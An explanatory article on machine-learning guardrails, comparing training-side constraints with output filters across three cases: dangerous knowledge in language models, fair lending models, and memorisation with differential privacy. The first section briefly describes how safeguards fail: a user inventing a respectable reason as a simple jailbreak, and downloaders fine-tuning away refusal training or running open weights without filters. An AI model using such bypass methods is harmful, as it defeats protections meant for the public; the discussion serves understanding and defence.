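# Guardrails in machine learning: limiting what a model learns and filtering what it produces

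## Where a guardrail can act in a machine-learning system

In machine learning, a guardrail is a technical measure meant to keep a system from harmful behaviour. For example, a bank may want its lending model not to disadvantage one group of applicants, and the maker of a chatbot may want it not to help anyone build a weapon. Developers can either limit what the model learns through its training data, mathematical form or training updates (a training-side constraint), or let it learn freely and add a separate check that blocks or changes what it produces (an output filter). Many systems also check the user's input, and the term "external filter" covers checks on both inputs and outputs.

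Nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned, but much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so removing it also makes the model less useful to doctors and chemists. A filter on the model's output leaves that knowledge in place for them, but it protects only while somebody keeps it running.

### Training as a search for parameters

A model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which textbooks write together as θ (theta). For an input x it returns an answer f(x; θ). Training needs a dataset D of n examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with the right answer yᵢ. It also needs a loss ℓ, a formula whose value is large when the model's answer is far from yᵢ and small when it is close. Finally, the developer fixes a set Θ (capital theta) of allowed parameter settings. Training looks for the setting with the smallest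 average loss:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all θ in Θ

In a simple lending model, x holds an applicant's income and debts, y records whether an earlier applicant repaid, and θ is a pair of weights, one for income and one for debts. In a language model, x is a stretch of text, y is the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, and θ is much larger. Beam, a language model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, and its first stage of training used 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

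No computer can try every θ, so training software starts with random values for θ, measures the loss on a small batch of examples, shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each shift is a training update. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and uses a broad body of data. Fine-tuning continues the same minimisation from the θ that pretraining found, with a smaller, chosen dataset as the new D.

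### The data, the allowed settings and the answer

A developer can change D by deleting examples or replacing them with others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for instance, removed text on dual-use biology from a language model's pretraining data. Deletion leaves the harmful settings in Θ and only makes training less likely to reach them. The developer finds out only after training whether the model can piece the missing knowledge together from what remains. The knowledge can also return after training. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, points out that a model cannot produce information absent from its pretraining unless someone teaches it to the model later or supplies it in the prompt. Both exceptions are large now that people can fine-tune models cheaply and models can search the web.

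Shrinking Θ is stricter. In the lending example, the developer could fix the weight on debts at zero, and it would stay there whatever the training data. More generally, the developer defines a quantity c(θ) that measures the harm and requires it to stay below some limit ε, which removes from Θ every setting that breaks the limit. A softer version changes the objective so that training minimises the average loss plus λ·c(θ), where λ sets how heavily the harm counts. A larger λ usually reduces the harm but doesn't guarantee that it stays below a given limit.

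These methods require a formula for c. One can be written for a gap between two groups' loan approvals, but nobody can write one for "helps someone build a weapon" in a network with half a trillion parameters. Related work tries to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that such proofs assume the test conditions match real use and do not yet scale to large models. So guardrails that act on Θ or the objective suit harms with an exact definition, and developers of large language models who want to limit what a model knows mostly work on D.

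The remaining option leaves f unchanged and passes its answer through a filter g, so that users see g(f(x)). Most such filters contain a classifier, a model that assigns an item to a category. The classifier gives each answer a score, for example between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold t, g returns the answer unchanged; otherwise, it returns a refusal. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also screen inputs this way. Some checks examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists small classifiers of this kind, called linear probes, among its members' detection methods.

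### Changing a model that has already learned

Two common techniques fall between these approaches, because they alter θ only after the model has picked up the harmful knowledge.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model keeps the knowledge but learns when not to use it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) identifies a weakness that better training would do little to fix. Whether a question about a pathogen is legitimate depends on who is asking and why, and the model has only the user's word for that. A user can invent a respectable reason, which is one of the simpler kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model give an answer its guardrails should prevent.

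Refusal training also makes a model less useful, an effect Reflection measured for Beam. On Reflection's own conversational test, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. During training, a round of reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded good refusals and good answers raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then merged the safety-trained model with one trained for general ability, which lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

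Unlearning aims deeper: it changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge. The developer names a forget domain, the subject the model should be bad at, and a retain domain, everything it should still do well. One standard recipe is to continue training on

minimise (loss on the retain domain) − λ · (loss on the forget domain)

so that updates push the model towards wrong answers on the one and right answers on the other. The trouble is that a high loss on the forget domain proves only that the model no longer gives the answers. The knowledge may still be in θ, suppressed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits unlearning with making models substantially safer, at some cost to good uses of the same knowledge, but finds that the effect often does not last and that other abilities can suffer.

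A guardrail's durability matters most for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers call the amount of further training needed to undo a guardrail its tamper resistance. An output filter on a downloaded model has zero tamper resistance, because whoever downloads the model can run it without the filter. Refusal training is part of the weights, but Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, points out that bad actors can easily fine-tune it away.

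*Position* also rates what each kind of intervention demands of the person making it. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply to a censor as well as to a safety team.

| | Filtering pretraining data | Changing the trained model | Control at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | pretraining pipeline | model weights | running system |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
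| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |

A company can adjust a filter within days of discovering a new jailbreak, but fully fixing a flaw in the pretraining data means training the model again.

### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

A filter can let a harmful item through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that watch other models for misbehaviour, uses the standard definitions of how often each happens:

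miss rate = harmful items missed / all harmful items

false-alarm rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful items are as well as on the filter.

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

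| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful, is therefore 95 out of roughly 1,095, or about 9%. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the same filter would flag 950 harmful exchanges and one harmless one, for a precision of 99.9%. Harm is rare in ordinary use and common in test sets, so a precision figure is of little use without the base rate of harm.

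Raising the threshold t makes the filter block fewer harmless exchanges but miss more harmful ones. If a better classifier reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.01% with recall unchanged, the filter would block about 100 harmless exchanges along with the 95 harmful ones, and precision would rise to nearly 50%. The 95% recall is an optimistic estimate if it was measured on ordinary harmful requests, because determined users reword theirs until one gets through.

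### The same errors in a data filter

A filter on training data is usually also a classifier, and it makes the same two errors with different consequences. A miss leaves a harmful document in D, where the model may learn from it. A false alarm deletes useful text, so no later user of the model benefits from it. Neither error is visible when it happens, and correcting either one after pretraining requires more training.

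If the filter from the example were applied to a billion documents, of which 100,000 were harmful, it would leave in 5,000 harmful documents and remove about a million harmless ones. A million documents is 0.1% of the collection, but false alarms are concentrated in text that resembles the target, so a filter for weapons biology is likely to remove far more than 0.1% of ordinary virology.

A filter can remove far more useful text from some fields than from others. Developers commonly clean web text with rules of thumb about the form of a page. In its work on Beam, Reflection checked what those rules, at their usual settings, would do to the mathematics, code and science pages it had decided to keep. They would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of those fields, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13% of the unique text in the whole mixture. The rules target low quality rather than danger,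 but a harm filter can wrongly remove text in the same way.

The company also published error rates for two filters that clean scanned documents. One finds pages where the transcription software got stuck repeating text, with 92.0% recall and 89.5% precision. The other finds blank or badly faded pages, with 96.5% recall and 98.2% precision. Each wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. The first filter's precision is probably lower because of the base rate again, with stuck pages being rarer than blank or faded ones.

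Harmful content is hard to filter out of training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several obstacles, including the cost of filtering, the many languages of the internet, cultural bias in judgements about content, and the dependence of harm on context. For example, the same virology paper could help one reader develop a vaccine and another do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. This is plausible because a classifier can detect a subject's vocabulary, while a habit such as flattery can appear in text about anything.

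### What developers use today

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is the most recent survey of practice. It covers misuse by non-state actors, chiefly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and maps five practices. Pretraining data filtering, which changes D, and post-training techniques, which include refusal training, act on the model. Monitoring, which serves as g, and access control, which determines who may send an x, act on deployment. The fifth practice, evaluation before release, tests the model without restricting it, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards to build and on what conditions to release the model.

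Nearly all the large companies have deployment measures, at least on paper. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found deployment measures in twelve companies' published policies and capability thresholds in nine. The protection a user gets depends on how the company offers the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models served online come with some built-in protection, such as input and output filters, while people who build on open models have to assemble their own.

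Beam is an open-weight model, so its developer, Reflection, could not count on g. Its safety work on D was fairly routine. Reflection removed duplicate and near-duplicate text, because a model is more likely to memorise what it sees repeatedly. It also filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. The company promises detection tailored to individual harms in future training. Beam therefore relies heavily on refusal training to guard against harmful requests, and a downloader can undo that training. Reflection defends the release partly on the grounds that, in its judgment, Beam adds no material risk beyond that of similar open-weight models already in circulation.

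## Fair lending models: constraints in training and corrections afterwards

A lending model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves applicants whose estimated probability is above a threshold. A developer can constrain the model during training to limit the gap between two groups' approval rates, or correct the gap afterwards. Researchers have argued for about a decade over which works better.

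### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that leaving such an attribute out of a model's inputs, or "fairness through unawareness", fails because of redundant encodings, which are other inputs that together reveal the missing attribute. A zip code, for instance, often correlates with race. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) warns that choosing a small set of predictors can widen disparities if the selection happens to favour those that carry information about the group.

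In an invented example, a lender has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group repaid. The model's two inputs are whether an applicant has a long credit history and whether they pay rent on time. An applicant's score is the share of past applicants with the same inputs, from both groups combined, who repaid.

| Applicants | Group A: repaid / defaulted | Group B: repaid / defaulted | Score |
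|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, rent on time | 30 / 3 | 15 / 2 | 90% |
| Long history, rent late | 15 / 6 | 10 / 4 | 71% |
| Short history, rent on time | 4 / 6 | 20 / 22 | 46% |
| Short history, rent late | 1 / 35 | 5 / 22 | 10% |

With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves everyone with a long credit history and nobody else. It makes 45 wrong decisions, refusing 30 people who would repay and approving 15 who would default. Although group membership is not an input, the lender approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and only 50% of those in group B, because many reliable payers in group B have short credit histories.

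### Monotonicity constraints

One way to limit a model is to restrict the shape of the function it can learn. Let z be an applicant's payment record, with higher values for better records, and let x be all the other inputs. A model f satisfies a monotonicity constraint on z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

In other words, the score may never fall as the payment record improves, provided that everything else stays the same.

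Unless constrained, a flexible model can easily learn to give people better credit scores for paying later. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a model on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users to predict who would default. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind on a bill, so the default rates for that range were mostly noise. The model reproduced this noise and gave people who were five or six months behind a lower predicted risk than people who were two or three months behind, so a customer could have improved their score by leaving a bill unpaid for longer.

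To prevent this, Wang and Gupta built the constraint into the parameters. Their model adds up one curve per input:

f(x) = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_D(x_D)

Each curve consists of straight segments joining 20 points, and training adjusts the heights of those points, β₁ to β₂₀. The curve never falls if β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ … ≤ β₂₀. Whenever a training update breaks that order, the software moves the heights to the nearest values that satisfy it. Every setting that would penalise a better payment record is therefore outside Θ, the set of allowed parameters.

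Many lenders use gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how common software packages enforce the monotonicity constraint in these models. XGBoost and LightGBM rule out branches that would break the order and limit the values at the ends of the remaining branches. CatBoost adjusts those values after each round of training.

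Statisticians had long used monotonicity to stop models from fitting noise. Wang and Gupta proposed using it to enforce two ethical principles. A model should not penalise people for good attributes, such as paying early, and it should favour the less fortunate when two candidates are otherwise equal. Under the second principle, a poor school's funding request never scores below an identical request from a rich one. They call the approach deontological because it sets a rule for how the model may treat each individual. Most fairness methods are consequentialist by comparison, since they are based on average outcomes across groups. One practical advantage of the rule is that it holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data, whereas a group average measured on one population may differ on the next.

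The constraint seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. With two inputs, Wang and Gupta's credit model was 81.55% accurate on test data without the constraint and 81.60% with it. With all 24 inputs and six constraints, accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, which they attributed to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed. Koklev's benchmark is a better guide to the effect because it covers five credit datasets (including the Taiwanese one) and three software packages. It measures AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. The constraints usually lowered AUC by less than 0.2% on large datasets, and by 2–3% on smaller ones where they applied to many inputs.

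Monotonicity does not close gaps between groups, however. The scores in the invented example already rise with a longer history and with punctual rent, and the lender still approves 90% of one group's creditworthy applicants and 50% of the other's. Even a constraint on group membership itself might leave a gap. Suppose a model never scores a poor student below an otherwise identical rich one. Rich students can still have the higher average score if they more often have other characteristics that the model rewards. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this for scores that are never negative:

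average score of rich students ≤ C × average score of poor students

For each combination of the other inputs, we can divide its frequency among rich students by its frequency among poor students. C is the largest of these ratios. If the groups have very different profiles, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

### Constraining the gap during training

To limit the gap itself, a developer first has to define it. The true positive rate (TPR) of a group is the share of its creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues call equal TPRs "equal opportunity". They also define a stricter condition, equalised odds, which additionally requires the lender to approve the same share of future defaulters in each group. They prefer both to demographic parity, which requires the same overall approval rate in each group, regardless of whether applicants repay. A lender could satisfy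 demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, and a perfect predictor would violate it wherever repayment rates differ between groups.

Equal opportunity, with some tolerance ε, turns training into a constrained problem:

minimise average loss subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ ε

The standard way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets a price on breaking the constraint:

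L(θ, λ) = average loss + λ · (|TPR_A − TPR_B| − ε)

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the objective L, while a second procedure raises the penalty weight λ for as long as the fairness gap exceeds ε. The developer therefore chooses the tolerance ε, and the algorithm finds the penalty weight needed to meet it.

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues made this practical for almost any kind of model by splitting the penalty into a separate amount for each applicant. If group A has the higher TPR, approving one more creditworthy applicant from group B reduces the penalty by λ divided by the number of creditworthy people in B. Approving one more from group A increases it by λ divided by the number in A. An ordinary training algorithm that accepts weighted examples can then be used without any changes for fairness. The procedure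 trains a model, updates λ, changes the weights and trains again.

In the invented example, set ε at 0.10. The decision turns on applicants with a short history who pay rent on time. Approving them would add 24 good loans and 28 bad ones, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 45 to 49. It would also cut the gap from 0.40 to 0.08. If L counts wrong decisions (and leaves out the constant λε, which doesn't affect the choice), the two options compare as follows:

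refuse them: 45 + 0.40λ

approve them: 49 + 0.08λ

The two are equal at λ = 12.5. Above that value, the trained model approves applicants in the third row of the table for both groups, so the lender accepts 98% of creditworthy applicants in A and 90% in B.

Agarwal and colleagues' full method usually returns a random mixture of models, which can meet the limit exactly. Here it would use the wider rule about 94% of the time and the original rule otherwise, making 48.75 wrong decisions on average. Many lenders would hesitate to decide loans at random, and the paper also describes a way to pick a single model with a small loss of accuracy or fairness.

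The constraint applies to the training data and holds only approximately for new applicants. The error shrinks as the number of training examples from each group grows, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. The method matched or beat the earlier methods they tried, and on most of the data it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Correcting the decisions afterwards also removed the disparity, but sometimes led to more errors.

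### Separate thresholds for each group

The correction used for comparison, from Hardt and colleagues, leaves the trained model alone and changes only the cut-off. An applicant from group A needs a score above t_A, and one from group B needs a score above t_B. This is called post-processing, a form of output filter.

To achieve equal opportunity, the developer picks a target TPR, finds the threshold that produces it in each group and adds up the resulting losses. The developer repeats this for different targets to find the one with the lowest total loss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a proof that, for a given set of predictions, the best rule with equal TPRs always uses group thresholds. Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because a single threshold per group rarely matches both the TPR and the share of defaulters approved across groups. The lender may have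 to use two thresholds for a group and decide at random for people who fall between them.

In the example, the lender could keep the threshold at 50% for group A and lower it to 40% for group B. It would then approve the third row only for group B, adding 20 good loans and 22 bad ones.

| Rule | Creditworthy approved, A | Creditworthy approved, B | Wrong decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no constraint | 90% | 50% | 45 |
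| Constrained training, single model | 98% | 90% | 49 |
| Group thresholds | 90% | 90% | 47 |

Group thresholds close the gap completely and make two fewer mistakes than the constrained model. The constrained model does not take group membership as an input, so to approve more people from group B it must also approve ten people from group A, six of whom default. If group membership were an input, constrained training could find the same rule that the thresholds apply.

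Hardt and colleagues tried several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a lender profits from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated what share of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
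| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Requiring equal opportunity removes that difference but lowers the lender's profit by about 7%. Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear this cost, since the lender can pay for a more accurate score and the applicants cannot. The percentages are illustrative because the data recorded default on any account, which is far more common than default on one new loan.

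### When correcting afterwards is enough

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if a score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, setting a threshold on that score for each group is close to the best possible fair rule. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed how badly such thresholds can perform when the score is not close to the best estimate.

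Their counterexample has only two inputs. In a lending version with round numbers, the inputs are group membership and payment record, and half of all applicants are creditworthy. Predicting creditworthiness from group membership alone is right 95% of the time, and predicting it from the payment record alone is right 90% of the time in either group. A model trained to give yes-or-no answers with the fewest errors will ignore the payment record and approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

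A correction applied afterwards can use only the model's answer and the applicant's group, which are now the same piece of information. It can equalise the groups only by ignoring both the answer and the group, so the corrected rule is wrong half the time. If the developer had constrained the training, the model would have relied on the payment record, with an error rate of 10% and equal treatment of the two groups. Woodworth and colleagues found the same failure in models that output a number instead of a yes or no, when the developer had limited them to a few inputs or to small weights. They concluded that developers have to account for discrimination during training.

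Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used six datasets of census and health survey records, none of them about lending, and measured violations of equalised odds. For each of 11 test scenarios, they trained 1,000 models of 20 types, some ordinary and some with fairness methods applied to the data or the training. They then took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and set a separate threshold for each group, with limits on the gap that ranged from strict to loose. In every scenario, that model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the margin of error.

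Cruz and Hardt attribute earlier results in favour of other methods to two flaws in the comparisons. Researchers had usually required group thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing constrained models some slack, and they had compared methods built on underlying models of different quality. To fix the second flaw, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model, choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy regardless of fairness, which showed how good the underlying scores were. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods can still help produce better scores.

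The two papers are compatible because Woodworth and colleagues' failures depend on the first model discarding information. Suppose the model in their example had used both inputs and reported probabilities. The estimated chance of repayment would be:

| | Good payment record | Bad payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 99% | 68% |
| Other group | 32% | under 1% |

Thresholds of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other would approve exactly the people with good payment records, the same rule that constrained training finds. The correction works because the payment record still affects the score.

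Cruz and Hardt suggest that their datasets contained no such failures because gradient boosting on large tables already produces nearly optimal probabilities. They did not test images or text. A lender with a flexible model and plenty of records therefore has little accuracy to gain from constrained training, but one that deliberately keeps its model simple could lose a lot of accuracy by relying on thresholds. Woodworth and colleagues' procedure constrains the training first, then uses fresh data to correct the remaining unfairness.

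Group thresholds can also increase a disparity that was small to begin with. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used thresholding tool in eight evaluations, two of them on loans. Where approval rates (or their equivalent) had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than 5 points, it increased the disparity in 3 of 4. All five failures in the high-disparity cases reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on, which suggests that the thresholds had been fitting noise. The consumer loan data grouped borrowers by income band rather than by race or sex.

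### Group membership at decision time

To apply group thresholds, a lender must know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. Constrained training needs that information only for past applicants, and the finished model can treat everyone with the same inputs alike. This difference matters legally in the United States, where courts have read the fair lending statutes as prohibiting both disparate treatment and disparate impact, as *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) explains. Disparate treatment is a decision intentionally based on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is a neutral-looking practice that produces disparities without sufficient justification, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business justification. A lower threshold for one race is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment, even when the lender sets it to reduce disparate impact.

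*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audited a large American online lender and found that its algorithm systematically benefited Black borrowers and men, because its risk estimates were inaccurate for some groups. Adding race and gender to the risk model would have corrected the estimates but broken the law.

*CAFP* (2026) proposes a correction that does not require knowing the applicant's group. The lender uses the model to score the applicant under each value of the protected attribute, for example once as a man and once as a woman, and averages the results. This removes the direct effect of the attribute but not the effect of inputs that stand in for it. In the invented example, the model has no input for group, so both runs would return the same score and the 40-point gap would remain.

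Constrained training fits the law on disparate impact better than later corrections do. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a plaintiff can defeat a lender's business justification by identifying an alternative that serves the lender's goals equally well with less disparate impact. Constrained training is a systematic way to search for such an alternative. The law is vague about how much accuracy a lender must give up, but *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that institutions often consider alternatives within one or two percentage points of the original model's performance. The constrained model in the example would just qualify, with accuracy of 75.5% against the original's 77.5%.

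Federal pressure to make that search weakened during 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The same month, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special credit programmes for underserved communities, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, has also cut back the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a widening legal battle over that change. In a case filed on 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers accuse the bureau of eliminating or narrowing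 three longstanding protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

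## Memorised text: private training and copy-blocking filters

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This can expose someone's phone number or infringe the copyright in a novel. Memorisation is one of the few harms of language models that developers can limit with a mathematical guarantee during training. They can also block copies in the output without changing the model.

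### Why models repeat their training data

A language model that has memorised a passage has the lowest possible loss on it. Learning grammar and common facts lowers the loss on millions of passages, whereas memorising one passage lowers it only on copies of that passage. Each extra copy in the training data pushes the model further towards memorising the passage, so repeated passages are the most likely to be memorised.

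Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. On a test set weighted towards repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorised share by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share of passages GPT-J completed, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, the researchers gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a model of similar size that had seen them in training.

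Repeating a passage in the training data raises a model's tendency to reproduce it more than proportionally. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) let models generate text freely. A passage with ten copies in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, deleting extra copies of text before training, is therefore an easy way to reduce memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word passage about wedding design that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text, even though its creators had already removed some duplicates.

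To find exact copies, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Identical passages end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single pass finds them all. They then deleted repeats of 50 tokens or more, which made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in a collection of news articles. They searched separately for documents that shared most of their five-token runs, such as advertisements that differ only in the name of a city.

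Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues compared two of these models on longer passages and measured a twentyfold drop in memorised text. Deduplication soon became routine, and OpenAI used it on DALL·E 2's training images.

Removing duplicates from the training data does not guarantee that a model won't memorise text. Carlini and colleagues found some memorisation of passages with only a few copies. A more recent method changes the loss instead of the data. *Apertus* (2025) describes a pair of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for which some tokens were left out of the loss so that the models were never trained to predict a passage without gaps. Even when passages were planted in the training data up to 128 times, the models recalled them no better than unrelated text. This is a strong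 result for models of that size, but it covers only the passages chosen for the test and sets no limit on what the models might reveal of others.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does set such a limit. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, so that the same data can produce different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra example. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

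Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under this inequality, one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (delta). S could be all the models that would complete a particular person's phone number. Because the inequality holds for every S, it covers paraphrases and indirect clues as well as exact copies. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, no example could affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

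The usual method, known as DP-SGD, changes the training update. Ordinary training computes an average gradient over a batch of examples, which is a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each parameter. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and clips it, which means shortening it if its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a limit C:

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

With C = 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. An unusual passage, which would otherwise produce a large gradient, can now have no more influence on the update than any other. The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B:

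update direction = (1/B) · (sum of clipped gradients + σ · C · z)

Here z contains one random draw from a normal distribution for each parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise. Google used a σ of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples for VaultGemma, its privately trained language model. With C = 1, a single example adds at most 1 to the sum in any direction, and the noise in that direction is typically around 0.61. A pattern that 100,000 examples share can add as much as 100,000 to the sum, so the noise barely affects it. Selecting the batches at random adds more privacy, because any given example is absent from most of them.

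### How repetition weakens the guarantee

At ε = 2, ignoring δ, the bound on the probability ratio is e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without a certain passage has a one-in-a-billion chance of completing it correctly. Adding the passage to the training data once can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a billion.

If the passage occurs three times, the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Removing each copy can change the probability by a factor of up to 7.4, so removing all three can change it by a factor of up to 7.4 × 7.4 × 7.4, or about 403, which is the bound for an ε of 6.

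| Copies in the training data | Effective ε | Largest probability ratio | Largest chance of completing the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 135 million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 1 in 830 |

Seven copies is a realistic case, since Google included some documents in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. It considered the sources of those documents especially good, and used most sources fewer than three times. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states that repeated sequences count as separate units. The limits given here are worst-case, and the true chance may be far smaller, but they show why a developer who wants a useful guarantee should also remove duplicates.

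### What VaultGemma gained and lost

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It is weaker for a long document that fills several sequences, or for a person whose details appear in many places. In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that a fact that occurs in a single sequence has essentially no effect on the model's answers, but the model can generally learn one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a unit when a developer can tell which user it came from.

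Google tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. It counted continuations that differed by up to 10% as approximate copies. VaultGemma produced no exact or approximate copies, while every ordinary Gemma model Google tested produced some. A million passages is a small sample of a 13-trillion-token dataset, so the test supports the mathematical guarantee but can't replace it.

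The loss in ability was large on three standard tests. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible ending to a short text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (2019) | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

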